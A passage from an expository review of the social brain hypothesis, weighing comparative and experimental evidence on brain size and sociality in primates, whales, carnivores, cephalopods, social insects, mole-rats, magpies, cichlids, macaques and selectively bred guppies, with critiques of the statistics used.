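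A constraint can certainly look like a cause in a regression, but that doesn't explain why DeCasien and colleagues found no link with group size. Suppose that larger groups select for larger brains, with a correlation of 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Suppose that larger brains then require more fruit, with a correlation of 0.5. Group size and fruit will correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. After controlling for fruit, the correlation between group size and brain size will be

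(0.6 − 0.3 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.3²)(1 − 0.5²)) ≈ 0.54

So the link would be slightly weaker, but still easy to find in a large sample.

Controlling for body size could distort the result far more. If larger brains also led to larger bodies, with a correlation of 0.95, the same calculation would give about 0.23, which a study with noisy records could easily miss. This is a problem only if brain size does affect body size. If larger bodies need larger brains to run them, researchers who leave out body size may attribute its effect on the brain to social life. Much of the dispute about group size is therefore about whether to control for body size.

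### Which measure of the brain to use

Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, argue that the conflicting results follow a pattern when grouped by how researchers measured the brain. They counted how many of 44 published analyses found a significant link between brain size and each kind of trait. Relative brain size here means any measure that controls for body size.

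| Measure of the brain | Link with social life | Link with ecology | Link with cognition or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative brain size | 7 of 15 | 6 of 7 for eating leaves (smaller brains); 1 of 5 for home range | 3 of 9 |
| Absolute brain size | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 8 of 9 |
| Neocortex ratio | 6 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 6 |
| Neocortex volume, whole or part | 4 of 6 | no studies | 8 of 8 |

Social life is associated with neocortex size and absolute brain size, while diet is associated with relative brain size. Wartel and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which fruit eating predicted the size of the whole brain and the number of females in a group predicted the size of the neocortex.

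The six out of six result for the neocortex ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. Stephan's collection is still the largest that separates the neocortex from the rest of the brain, so the studies probably share much of their data. Shultz and Dunbar acknowledge this overlap, and also that researchers may not have reported non-significant results.

Harry Jerison introduced the correction for body size because he wanted to subtract the tissue that runs the body and see how much was left for thinking. Shultz and Dunbar prefer absolute size. They argue that the neocortex does not grow in step with the body, and that an animal's ability to process information depends on how much neocortex it has. In their view, correcting for body size turns a question about ability into one about what it takes to grow a large brain. This argument is reasonable when the subject is cognition. But long life, a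 large home range and many other traits also go with being big, and researchers who ignore body size can mistake any of them for the reason a species has a large brain.

Shultz and Dunbar then ran a path analysis, a set of linked regressions used to represent causal hypotheses. They predicted each trait from all the others and drew an arrow wherever the best model kept a predictor. Species with larger brains had larger bodies, lived in larger groups and ate more fruit. When Shultz and Dunbar analysed the neocortex separately from the rest of the brain, species that lived in larger groups had a larger neocortex, while species that ate more fruit had a smaller neocortex but a larger remainder of the brain. They conclude that social life is related to the neocortex and ecology to the rest of the brain.

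The arrows do not show the direction of cause, since group size helped to predict neocortex size and vice versa. Powell and colleagues had already objected in 2017 that path analysis cannot discover causes from correlations, because it only arranges regression coefficients to fit an assumed causal account.

In the same study, Shultz and Dunbar recorded whether each species shows behaviours such as tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and forming coalitions, and found that these tend to occur together. They infer that primates have a general, flexible intelligence that they use for both social life and foraging. If so, comparing brain sizes can't easily show which use came first.

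### Dunbar's 2026 reply

In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) tries to establish the order in which brain and body size evolved. According to the brain lag hypothesis, a lineage first evolves a larger body and its brain catches up later. In 1999 Robert Deaner and Charles Nunn tested this by comparing pairs of related species. If brains lag, the larger-bodied species in a recently separated pair should have a small brain for its size, and this difference should disappear in older pairs. They found no such trend.

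When Dunbar reran their analysis with newer dates for when the species separated, the trend appeared, though time since separation explained only about 20% of the variation. In lemurs and their relatives, brains caught up with roughly the size expected for the body and then stayed there, while in many monkeys and apes they kept growing past it.

Dunbar ties this extra growth to group size. Across the pairs, differences in group size and differences in relative brain size had a correlation of 0.61. Deaner and Nunn, using older records, had found no correlation. Relative brain size also tended to be larger in species that eat more fruit and in species that spend more time on the ground, which he treats as a sign of danger from predators. He concludes that danger selected for larger groups, that larger groups selected for larger brains, and that fruit supplied the energy. He says that the two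 studies reporting no link between brain size and group size "unwittingly tested hypotheses about constraints".

The fruit result can't support that conclusion, because we would see the same result if finding fruit had selected for larger brains. Dunbar infers the direction of cause from another test, which compared six possible causal orders of group size, brain size and body size. Only the order in which group size affects brain size and brain size affects body size was statistically significant (p = 0.028). However, the reverse order, in which body size affects brain size and brain size affects group size, implies the same pattern of correlations. With about two dozen pairs, chance could easily make one order significant and the other not.

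This order also fits awkwardly with the lag, in which bodies grow before brains. Dunbar answers that a larger body is easier to evolve, and that early body growth freed energy that later went into the brain. That may be right, but it makes body size both a condition for a large brain and a consequence of one.

### How the choice of line changes the result

Much of Dunbar's evidence also depends on how he fits a line to his data. Ordinary regression assumes that the horizontal measure has no error. Field records contain many errors, which make the fitted line too flat. Dunbar prefers reduced major axis regression, which allows for error in both measures.

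The slope of the ordinary line always equals the slope of the reduced major axis line multiplied by the correlation. The reduced major axis line is therefore steeper whenever the correlation is less than perfect, and it can be steep even when two measures are almost unrelated. In the 2026 paper the slopes are 0.005 and 0.0113, a ratio of 0.44, and the correlation is 0.445. Dunbar reads the difference in slope as a sign that his data contain several grades, or levels, of species. But any data with a correlation of 0.445 would show the same proportional difference, whether or not they contained grades.

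He then looks for the grades by sorting the pairs by how far they lie from a sloping line. This gives five clusters, and allowing for them raises the share of variation explained from 20% to 89%. We should expect most of this improvement, because cutting a cloud of points into strips parallel to a line leaves the points in each strip close to a line. Real grades might exist, but this procedure would probably produce clusters even if they didn't.

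In the neocortex manuscript, Dunbar reports that relative neocortex size explains about 10% of the variation in group size with an ordinary regression line and about 75% with the line he prefers. The correlation is 0.31 with either line. He also doesn't use phylogenetic methods, partly because they made no difference in some 30 earlier tests of brain size and group size.

Before the current dispute, Deaner et al. (2000) pointed out in *Comparative tests of primate cognition* that researchers scale the parts of the brain in substantially different ways and seldom acknowledge it.

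### Seeing, moving and thinking

Song, Heldstab and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size*, tested how well brain size predicted four brain functions in various sets of primate species. The functions were running the body, processing sensory input, controlling movement, and cognition. Brain size predicted body size, their measure of running the body, best. It predicted the other three somewhat less well, and about equally.

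So a large brain in a primate is as much a sign of fine senses and skilled movement as of cleverness. A monkey with sharp colour vision and dexterous hands needs brain tissue to run them, and might have a larger brain than its relatives even if its social life were no harder. The result does not show that senses or movement came first. Senses, movement and cleverness evolved together, so it is difficult to attribute extra tissue to any one of them.

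DeCasien, Barton and Higham, in *Understanding the human brain*, make a more specific case for vision. Visual processing occupies more than half of the neocortex in some monkeys and apes, and the relative sizes of two visual structures account for about 35–45% of the variation in relative brain size across species. Even a correlation with neocortex size may therefore partly reflect vision. This would not rule out social causes, since monkeys use vision to recognise faces and read gestures as well as to spot ripe fruit. DeCasien and colleagues also cite evidence that, among primates active by day, those in larger groups tend to have larger visual systems. They conclude that the evidence "does not clearly support" the social brain hypothesis, but suggest that social life may have shaped particular brain systems without enlarging the whole brain.

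### What better data could settle

Researchers could measure the neocortex in many more species to test whether Dunbar's correlation depends on Stephan's sample. Powell and colleagues had whole-brain sizes for about a hundred species, while Wartel and colleagues had neocortex volumes and full records for only 40. With agreed rules for counting a group, researchers could also settle whether spider monkeys live in small groups or large ones.

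Better measures of social complexity would also help. Group size is easy to count, but an animal in a group of 40 may have only a few relationships that matter to it. Dunbar's 1992 paper suggested that the strain comes from relationships inside small grooming cliques rather than from the number of pairs in the whole group. Different measures might also give different answers. *Why big brains?* reports that diet appeared in every best model of primate brain size, but also that two measures of social life were linked to the size of the whole brain.

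Measuring the parts of the brain that handle social information might separate social demands from visual ones. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* argues for comparing specific regions instead of whole brains. The samples so far are small. An earlier study by the same team used 29 scans from five species, and found that daily travel distance had about ten times as much influence on whole-brain size as group size did.

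Testing the animals' cognition directly avoids the question of what brain size means. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) tested 96 lemurs from six species in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, the study that included the watched-plate experiment. Species that live in larger groups did better on the social task but not on a non-social one, as a specifically social explanation predicts. But six species are a very small sample for a comparison, and Shultz and Dunbar note that researchers have run standard cognitive tests on fewer than two dozen of the 250 or so primate species.

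More data would help less with the dispute over constraint and selection. Both sides expect large-brained species to eat richer food, so confirming this would not settle the dispute. Diet, home range and group size also tend to vary together across primate species, and researchers cannot create new species in which they vary separately. The direction of cause is equally hard to establish, because Dunbar himself holds that group size affects the neocortex over evolutionary time and that the neocortex affects group size in living animals.

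Evidence about when traits evolved could narrow the possible explanations. Shultz and Dunbar point out that stable groups appeared in primates when they switched from being active at night to being active by day, whereas tool use and the extraction of hidden foods occur in only a few lineages, most of them recent. This is a good argument against tool use as the original reason for large primate brains, but not against eating fruit, which needs no tools.

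## Comparisons across other animals

Monkeys and apes share more than social life, including good eyesight, skilled hands and common ancestors, so a pattern that appears only among them may have some other cause. Birds, whales, mole-rats and wasps evolved social life separately. If dealing with companions makes a large brain worthwhile, social species in those groups should also tend to have larger brains than solitary ones.

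### Pairs instead of groups

Dunbar and Shultz accept that brain size rises steadily with group size only in monkeys and apes. In other mammals and in birds, they report that species that form lasting pairs have larger brains than species that mate with several partners. They argue that bonded pairs have to coordinate closely, and that monkeys and apes extended this kind of relationship to other members of the group.

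They also cite fossil evidence that brains grew faster relative to bodies in mammal groups where more of the living genera have bonded societies. Cats, nearly all of them solitary, show little growth in relative brain size over their whole history, while the dog family and the monkeys and apes show accelerating growth. This assumes that the social lives of living genera are a fair guide to those of their extinct relatives.

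Pair bonds could go with larger brains because fathers help to feed the young, even if mates are not hard to understand. Isler and van Schaik found that carnivores whose group members help to feed the young can have large brains without breeding more slowly, and a father who brings food gives the same kind of help.

Other comparisons give the pair-bond account mixed support. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that bat species with monogamous females have larger brains. It also cites a study of African cichlid fishes in which females that cared for their young alone had larger brains than females that shared the work with a male. The cichlid result fits neither explanation, since a lone mother has no partner to understand or rely on for help.

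### Whales and dolphins

Fox, Muthukrishna and Shultz (2017) compared 46 species of whales and dolphins. After controlling for body size, they found no straight-line relationship between brain size and group size, but a curve that rose and then fell did fit the data. They then sorted the species into those that live mostly alone and gather briefly to feed or migrate, those in mid-sized groups, and those in "mega-pods" of dozens to hundreds. Species in mid-sized groups had the largest brains for their body size, about 35% larger than those of mostly solitary species by the paper's estimate, though the 95% interval runs from 5% smaller to 90% larger.

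Fox and colleagues think animals benefit most from social skills when they all know one another and meet regularly, which is easier in a group of moderate size. To check this, they searched the literature for eight kinds of social behaviour, including alliances, group hunting, social learning and care of other animals' young. Species with larger brains showed more of them, even after the researchers allowed for how much had been published about each species. Birds show a similar curve. In research that Basava and colleagues cite, species in groups of about 5 to 30 had larger relative brain sizes than solitary species or those in large flocks. This makes the whale curve less likely to be an accident of one data set.

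Food is linked to brain size in whales too, as species with larger brains for their bodies ate more kinds of prey. Muller and Montgomery (2019), in *Co‐evolution of cerebral and cerebellar expansion in cetaceans*, reanalysed existing data on the cerebrum and cerebellum of 17 species. They found no linear link between the size of either and social complexity, but a possible link with the variety of the diet. Their test could have missed a curved relationship like the one Fox and colleagues found. Their other result is harder to dismiss. Both parts of the brain grew most before the main living groups of whales had separated, so differences among living species may reveal little about why whales evolved such large brains.

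### Carnivores

An early comparison of mammals linked social living to larger brains in carnivores. John Finarelli and John Flynn then studied relative brain size in 289 living and extinct carnivore species. The link did not hold across the order, because the dog family had skewed the earlier result, according to Time's *Social Animals*. Even in that family, larger brains may have come first and made social life easier, according to Live Science's *New Questions About Purpose of Big Brains*.

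Dunbar and Shultz count the dog family as evidence for the social brain hypothesis, while Finarelli and Flynn treat it as the exception. They disagree mainly about how much evidence one family can provide. If large brains and social habits both date from early in the family's history, its many species count as little more than one observation.

Swanson, Holekamp and colleagues (2012), in *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans*, used CT scans of skulls to measure the brain cavities of 36 species. They combined group size, hunting party size and group cohesion into one score for social complexity. The score was not linked to overall brain size, and the species that mainly ate other vertebrates had the largest brains. But more social species had a larger cerebrum, the part that includes the cortex, relative to the rest of the brain.

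Swanson and colleagues also found that when one region was relatively large, others tended to be small. Social life may therefore change how a brain is divided up without making it bigger. Similarly, social measures in primates correlate better with the neocortex than with the whole brain. If social life changed the proportions of the brain rather than its size, the benefits of social skill only had to offset the extra energy that cortical neurons use compared with the tissue they replaced, not the energy used by a larger brain.

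*Why big brains?* identifies home range size as the ecological trait most closely tied to brain size in carnivores. Reptiles fit neither the social nor the ecological explanation. Basava and colleagues cite a comparison in which solitary reptiles had larger brains for their body size than social ones, and habitat complexity made no difference.

### Large brains without a society

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish last shared an ancestor with vertebrates more than 500 million years ago. They have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates relative to body size, and some of them use tools, solve problems and play. Yet most are solitary, and octopuses have no lasting groups to manage. Many breed once and die, and they give their young little or no care. Basava and colleagues found records of cannibalism in 21 of their 79 species, with no data for most of the others.

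One member of the team, Michael Muthukrishna, had earlier helped to build a mathematical model of how culture could enlarge brains. Unexpectedly, larger brains could also evolve in the model among animals that learn alone, by trial and error, if what they learn gives them access to enough food. The team calls this the asocial brain hypothesis. It predicts larger brains in richer habitats, a wider range of behaviour in larger-brained species, and a weak, absent or negative link between brain size and sociality.

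The team registered its predictions publicly in advance, which makes it harder to choose a hypothesis to suit the results. It then searched 3,933 papers for data on 115 traits. The 79 species are all those with usable measurements of an adult brain, about a tenth of the 820 or so living species. The statistical models controlled for shared ancestry and for the length of the mantle, the sac that holds the animal's organs. The table gives brain size on a logarithmic scale, in standard deviations.

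| Trait | Estimated difference in brain size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Living on or near the seafloor, not in open water | 0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Greater minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Greater maximum depth | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
| Living in schools, not alone | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |
| More kinds of prey | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.25 |
| More kinds of predator | 0.08 | −0.11 to 0.27 |
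| More foraging behaviours | −0.06 | −0.30 to 0.18 |
| More defensive behaviours | −0.04 | −0.25 to 0.23 |

Cephalopod species that live near the seafloor or in shallow water have larger brains, but species that live in schools do not. The estimate for schooling was almost the same (−0.24) among the 54 squid and cuttlefish species, so the result is not due only to octopuses, which are mostly solitary.

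Basava and colleagues describe the link with habitat as about two-thirds as strong as the link with body length, estimated at about 0.75. This overstates the importance of habitat. The habitat estimate of 0.58 is the whole difference between two kinds of habitat, whereas 0.75 is the difference for each standard deviation of length, and two species can be several standard deviations apart. The interval for habitat is also wide, and at its lower end the difference is very small.

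Cephalopods show that animals can evolve large brains without a complex society. They are also evidence against any general rule that animals living in groups have larger brains, since the interval for schooling allows at most a small positive effect. And they show that a short life with no parental care does not prevent a large brain, which is hard to reconcile with explanations based on long life.

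They are a much weaker test of the social brain hypothesis. Dunbar's version is about lasting ties between individuals, and a school of squid may have no more of these than a herd of antelope. The closest thing to a test is a group of 11 species that tolerate neighbours, some of which form pairs. Their brains were somewhat larger (0.37, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.79), as Dunbar would expect, but the category is small and mixes very different animals.

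The study also doesn't confirm the details of the team's own explanation. The team didn't measure how much food each species could find, but used habitat as a stand-in because shallow water and the seafloor are generally richer and more varied. Brain size had no link with the number of kinds of prey or the range of foraging or defensive behaviour, contrary to the prediction. Records of behaviour are patchy, so this may reflect poor data, but the result still doesn't support the hypothesis. The prediction about sociality was also easy to satisfy, because only a clearly positive link would have contradicted it. Basava and colleagues acknowledge that species with large brains may have been better able to move into demanding habitats, or that some third trait may explain both brain size and habitat.

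Cephalopods also adjust their camouflage and mimicry to the other species around them, and they have long competed with fish and hidden from them. Humphrey argued that companions are harder to deal with than termite mounds because they react, but predators and prey react too. Some cephalopods may therefore have benefited from predicting other animals while interacting little with their own species, though counting the kinds of predator they face is too crude to test this.

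### Colonies that share the work

In wasps, social life seems to go with relatively smaller mushroom bodies, the brain regions insects use for learning, spatial memory and combining information from different senses. O'Donnell, Bulova and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed cognition and social brains*, compared 29 species, from solitary wasps to those with large colonies. Mushroom bodies were relatively smaller in the social species, while the regions that process smell and sight did not vary with social structure. The team proposed the distributed cognition hypothesis, which holds that members of a colony can rely on what others know and communicate, so each can manage with less brain tissue.

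The evidence is weaker than a sample of 29 species suggests, because sociality arose only once in the sample, which makes the comparison close to a single observation. Pahlke, Seid and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Loss of Sociality Is Accompanied by Reduced Neural Investment* that the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for ancestry. Colony size also made no difference among the social wasps, although we might expect a colony of thousands to save more brain tissue than a colony of twenty if sharing the work saves any.

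Pahlke and colleagues studied the reverse change, from social to solitary life, in two related sweat bees. *Augochlorella aurata* lives in small colonies, and *Augochlora pura* has gone back to living alone. They caught seven females of each species in early summer, when even the social species has no workers yet, so that company could not have affected the bees' brains. The part of the mushroom bodies they measured made up 8.0% of the brain in the social species and 5.3% in the solitary one, with no overlap between individuals. These percentages fit the social brain hypothesis, but much of the gap comes from the rest of the brain, because the solitary bees are bigger and have larger brains. The absolute volume of the measured part did not differ significantly between the species (0.014 cubic millimetres in the social one and 0.012 in the solitary one).

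The two results could both be right. A typical *Augochlorella* colony has a queen and about four workers, while the wasp colonies ranged in size from 20 to 4,000. Mushroom bodies may grow while a society is small and each bee still does every job, then shrink once workers specialise. *Sexual dimorphism and morphological integration in the orchid bee brain* offers the same idea as a speculative explanation for why female orchid bees have relatively large mushroom bodies.

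When his wasp results came out, Sean O'Donnell told National Geographic that mole-rats should follow the same pattern. *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains* (Kverková, Bělíková and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 11 African mole-rat species. All live underground and eat the buried parts of plants, but three are solitary and the others live in families. In the most social species, only a few animals breed, and most of their young stay on as helpers. Naked mole-rat colonies can reach 295 members. The researchers turned brains into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei that carried a marker for neurons.

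Solitary species had more neurons in the forebrain, and species with larger groups had fewer in the cortex. The solitary species are not necessarily cleverer, because they also have larger bodies, and brain size relative to body size did not differ. O'Donnell's prediction held for the naked mole-rat, which had the smallest brain and the fewest neurons even for its size, but not for the other highly social species. The naked mole-rat may also have less energy to spare for its brain because it is small, almost hairless and barely controls its own temperature.

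Mole-rats are stronger evidence against the idea that bonding selects for large brains. They form lasting pairs, recognise individuals, dig cooperatively and raise young together, but none of this is associated with extra neurons. Kverková and colleagues argue that mole-rats lack only the Machiavellian part of social life, so this part must be what enlarged brains in other animals. But almost any result would have fitted their argument. They said beforehand that if competition matters, *Cryptomys* mole-rats might have larger brains, because helpers in that genus have a better chance of breeding. They also said that finding no difference, as they did, would point to competition, since mole-rats probably don't scheme at all. They mention too that burrows protect mole-rats from predators. If danger favours both large groups and large brains in other animals, the link between group size and brain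 size would be missing in mole-rats for a reason unrelated to scheming.

### Rivals and relatives

Drexel University's *Do Insect Societies Share Brain Power?* gives O'Donnell's explanation for why wasps and monkeys might differ. Most vertebrate groups contain unrelated animals that compete for resources and form alliances, whereas an insect colony is usually a family and "often succeeds or fails as a unit". A monkey that outmanoeuvres a rival may raise more young at the rival's expense, and she will keep meeting that rival. A worker wasp gains little by outwitting her sister, because both pass on their genes mainly through their mother's offspring, so she does better to share what she knows and specialise.

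On this view, social life selects for larger brains where individuals have partly opposed interests and deal with each other repeatedly, and it can allow smaller brains where close relatives divide the work. The whales seem to fit, since members of a mega-pod probably deal with any one companion less often. But this interpretation combines results from very different animals, and several cases do not fit it well.

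- **Bonded pairs.** Mates share their offspring, so their interests are more closely aligned than those of most group members, yet Dunbar and Shultz report large brains in pair-bonded species. Mates can still desert or cheat, but help with feeding the young is at least as good an explanation.
- **The dog family.** Wolves and many of their relatives live in packs built around a breeding pair and its young, which should reduce the pressure for a large brain.
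- **Weaver ants.** Perl and colleagues cite a comparison in which these ants, which have huge colonies and elaborate division of labour, had larger brains and larger mushroom bodies than a related species with small colonies. An enzyme that indicates energy use was less active in their mushroom bodies, so the larger brains may not have used more energy.

Kinship may matter less than whether group members compete to breed. *Reduced neural investment in post-reproductive females of the bee Ceratina calcarta* compares two species of small carpenter bee. In one, sisters sometimes share a nest, and the dominant sister has enlarged mushroom bodies. In the other, mothers live with their newly emerged daughters and have smaller mushroom bodies than females that are just founding a nest. Both groups are families, but only the sisters have a dominance hierarchy. However, the mothers are also older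 and near the end of their breeding lives, which could explain the difference without rivalry.

Sweat bees offer a better test because their family has evolved social living several times and lost it even more often, among species that otherwise live in similar ways. Each change is a separate observation, so researchers could compare colonies with and without contests over breeding to see whether the mushroom bodies change with the contests or with colony size.

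## Differences within species and selection experiments

Species always differ in more than their social lives, and statistical controls can't remove every other difference. Two magpies from neighbouring parks differ in little except the birds they live with, so if the one from the larger group learns faster, diet and ancestry are less likely to be the reason. A researcher can also follow both birds to see which raises more young. Experimenters can go further by choosing which animals live with others, or which ones breed.

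Studies within a species are hard to interpret because living with others can change an animal's brain during its life, and its young don't inherit such changes. The social intelligence hypothesis is about evolution, so it requires that cleverer animals leave more young and that the young inherit what made their parents clever. An improvement in learning that company produces within one lifetime is evidence about development, and it bears on evolution only if selection favoured the ability to develop in this way.

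### Learning and breeding in wild magpies

Ashton, Ridley and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness in Australian magpies*, studied wild magpies in the parks of Guildford, Western Australia. They live in stable groups of 3 to 12, defend territories and help to raise one another's young. The team gave four tasks to 56 adults from 14 groups, testing each bird with no other magpie within ten metres and using mozzarella as the reward.

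To test self-control, they put the cheese inside a clear tube and counted how many attempts a bird needed before it reliably went round to the open end instead of pecking at the wall. To test learning, they hid cheese under one of two lids in different shades of blue until the bird chose the right shade in 10 of 12 consecutive trials. A day later they switched which shade hid the cheese to see how quickly the bird could learn the opposite rule. To test memory, they baited one of eight wells and checked whether the bird could find it 24 and 48 hours after learning where it was.

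Birds from larger groups did better on all four tasks. Group size predicted their scores better than body weight, foraging efficiency or wariness of new objects did. Birds that were good at one task tended to be good at the others, and a single combined score accounted for 64.6% of the variation. The scores were consistent when the team repeated the tests two weeks later with apparatus that looked different but worked the same way.

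The team then tested young birds 100, 200 and 300 days after they left the nest. Group size made no difference at 100 days, but birds from larger groups did better at 200 and 300 days. This suggests the difference develops as the birds grow up. The evidence is thin, with only 15 birds tested at 200 days and 10 at 300. The 100-day test was also cruder, because the youngest birds could not complete the two colour tasks.

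Among 22 females in the study, those with higher combined scores hatched more clutches a year, and more of their young left the nest and survived to independence. This held whatever the size of the group, so the extra helpers in large groups don't fully explain it. This is direct evidence that cleverer females raised more offspring. But the hypothesis requires social skill to improve breeding success, and all four tasks test general learning ability. Nobody knows why the high scorers did better. They were not more efficient at finding food (the correlation was 0.06), although they may have brought their chicks better food.

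Large groups might also hold better territories. Ashton and colleagues found that adults in larger groups did not feed their young more often, and that heavier birds did not score higher. In a review the same year, *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018) conceded that the quality of the food could still differ. They suggested comparing the birds' diets by analysing stable isotopes in their tissues. To test whether group size itself causes the difference in learning, researchers could move eggs or chicks between groups, though in the wild this may work only in species whose groups breed at the same time and accept strangers' young.

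### Do the magpies inherit it?

Clever mothers can only drive evolution if their young inherit some of the cleverness. Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Heritability of cognitive performance in wild Western Australian magpies*, compared mothers with their offspring on the two-shade learning task. Heritability is the share of the differences between individuals that comes from genes, although this estimate would also include anything else mothers pass on. The estimates were −0.12 at 100 days, 0.09 at 200 and −0.05 at 300. Heritability can't be negative, so these are best read as noisy estimates of a small value or zero. Group size again predicted learning at 300 days, but this time not at 200.

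The team reports a standard error of only 0.084 for the last estimate, which seems far too small for a sample of 12 mothers. With 12 pairs of standardised scores that are nearly unrelated, the slope of a regression line has a standard error of about 1/√10, or 0.32. The team doubles the slope because it compares the young with only one parent, which raises the standard error to about 0.63. By this calculation, the data can't rule out even a high heritability.

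For other wild birds, the review *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* reports that spatial memory is highly heritable in mountain chickadees, which store food and have to find it again, but that learning shows no significant heritability in magpies or in toutouwai, a New Zealand robin. Low heritability today would not rule out past selection on learning, because strong selection tends to use up the genetic variation it acts on. But it would mean that the breeding advantage of clever magpies now does little to make the next generation cleverer.

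### Which part of company matters

If keeping track of relationships improves a magpie's cognition, birds that deal with more companions should learn faster. Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies*, recorded who interacted with whom and found a more complicated pattern. Birds that were attacked more often learned faster, while those that started more fights tended to learn more slowly. Birds involved in aggression with more members of their group also did worse. Birds that are often attacked may benefit from learning which postures and calls come before an attack. It is equally possible that bold, aggressive birds choose a lid too hastily. *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine* found no apparent link between cognitive performance and interactions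 with neighbouring groups or other species.

Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, asked whether general learning ability and social ability are related. In the social task, a bird watched a person hide cheese in one of eight wells and then had to find it. The other three tasks tested learning, spatial memory and choosing the larger of two amounts of food. Among the 36 birds that finished all four, the three physical tasks contributed to one combined score, while the social task contributed mostly to a second, separate score. If this is right, we can learn little from the earlier magpie result about how well these birds read one another.

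The separation is tentative because no two tasks had a statistically significant correlation. The first combined score accounted for 41% of the variation, but with four tasks it has to account for at least 25% even when they are unrelated. The social task also required little social understanding, since a bird could solve it by remembering where a hand went, without any idea of what the person knew or wanted.

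### Fish with many neighbours

Ma, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes*, compared two populations of *Neolamprologus brevis*, a small cichlid fish that shelters in empty snail shells in Lake Tanganyika. At one site the shells lie packed together, and a fish had on average 5.9 others within half a metre. At the other site, 14 kilometres away, the shells lie more than ten metres apart, and most fish had only the mate that shared their shell. In videos of 17 fish, those at the crowded site interacted socially about seven times as often (0.83 times a minute against 0.12), but fish at both sites fed at about the same rate.

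The team then dissected 19 other fish from the crowded site and 24 from the sparse one. For a fish of average weight, the brain was about 17% larger at the crowded site. The telencephalon, the front part of the brain, which helps fish recognise others and make social decisions, was also about 15% larger relative to the rest of the brain. The hypothalamus, which regulates hormones, was about 10% smaller.

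The differences are large, but the study compares only two sites. Anything else that differs between them, such as the number of predators, could have produced the result, and catching more fish at the same two sites would not rule this out. We also do not know whether the crowded fish inherit larger brains or develop them in response to crowding. Raising young from both sites in the same conditions could show which.

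The result also fits poorly with Dunbar's version of the hypothesis. Dunbar and Shultz expect bonded pairs to have the larger brains, but the fish living as pairs have the smaller ones, and the crowded fish don't form stable groups. Frequent dealings with many neighbours fit these data better than close bonds do.

### Macaques with companions they did not choose

In a 2011 study, Sallet and colleagues scanned captive rhesus macaques housed in groups of different sizes. *A Neural Circuit Covarying with Social Hierarchy in Macaques*, a later study from the same project, reports that the monkeys' social networks ranged from one to seven animals and that the needs of unrelated experiments determined the numbers. The monkeys therefore did not choose how much company they had, whereas wild animals partly do. Those in larger networks had more grey matter in the middle of the superior temporal sulcus,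 a groove along the side of the brain, and in parts of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Activity in the two areas was also more closely coordinated in monkeys with larger networks, according to the commentary *Status and the Brain*.

This is close to an experiment, but the researchers did not assign monkeys to groups at random, so a quarrelsome monkey might have ended up in a small group because it was quarrelsome. They also didn't scan the animals before and after a move. Rank could also be responsible, because larger groups have more of a pecking order. The later study analysed rank separately and linked it to a different set of regions, below the cortex. In that sample, rank and network size were not significantly correlated.

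Free-ranging macaques show a similar pattern. *Social connections predict brain structure in a multidimensional free-ranging primate society* reports that adults with more social partners had a larger mid-superior temporal sulcus and a larger part of the insula, a region that researchers associate with empathy. Rank made no difference. These monkeys chose their partners, so having larger regions may have led them to form more partnerships. That explanation is less plausible for the captive monkeys, whose companions were chosen for them. Among infants, brain structure was unrelated to the mother's rank or number of partners, which suggests that the difference appears later in life.

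The macaque scans come closer than any other within-species evidence to testing whether the extra tissue does the social modelling, because the grey matter that varies with the number of companions is in regions that respond to social information. But the scans don't show whether monkeys with more grey matter predict their companions any better, and the difference in grey matter probably developed during the animals' lives.

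If brains do grow in response to company, an animal could save some of the energy a large brain constantly uses by growing the extra tissue only when it has companions to deal with. Selection might then favour a flexible brain over one that is always large. Such growth would also complicate comparisons between species, since a museum's specimens may have small brains partly because those animals lived alone in cages.

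### Raising animals in company or alone

Many laboratory studies assign animals to social conditions at random, or nearly so. The 2018 review by Ashton and colleagues lists 22 studies of how social conditions affect brains or learning within a species, with subjects from pond snails to rats. Nineteen found a positive effect, one found a negative effect, one had mixed results, and one, on tree skinks, found no effect.

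Many of the experiments compare animals raised in groups with animals raised alone, and isolation is stressful for a social species. An isolated rat may learn badly because it is distressed, in which case the experiment measures the harm done by isolation, not the mental demands of living in a group. Experiments that vary group size avoid this problem. In one cited in the review, cichlids of another species were raised in groups of different sizes, and group size affected both their brain structure and their social competence, meaning how well they adjust their behaviour to the fish around them. Desert locusts also have larger brains when they swarm than when they live alone, but nobody supposes that they keep track of other individuals in the swarm, so larger brains in groups need not result from tracking relationships.

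### Guppies bred for larger brains

None of these studies changes what animals inherit, but Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their colleagues did so by breeding guppies for brain size. They could weigh a brain only by killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two clutches first. They then worked out how far each parent's brain weight departed from what its body length predicted, added the two parents' figures, and bred from the offspring of the pairs with the highest and lowest totals. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the method. The team did this three times, starting with 75 pairs each time, to produce three large-brained lines and three small-brained ones.

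*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that brain size relative to body size differed by 9% between the large-brained and small-brained lines after two generations. By the fifth generation the difference was 15.4%, and the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons. This fast response means that wild guppies already carry plenty of inherited variation in brain size.

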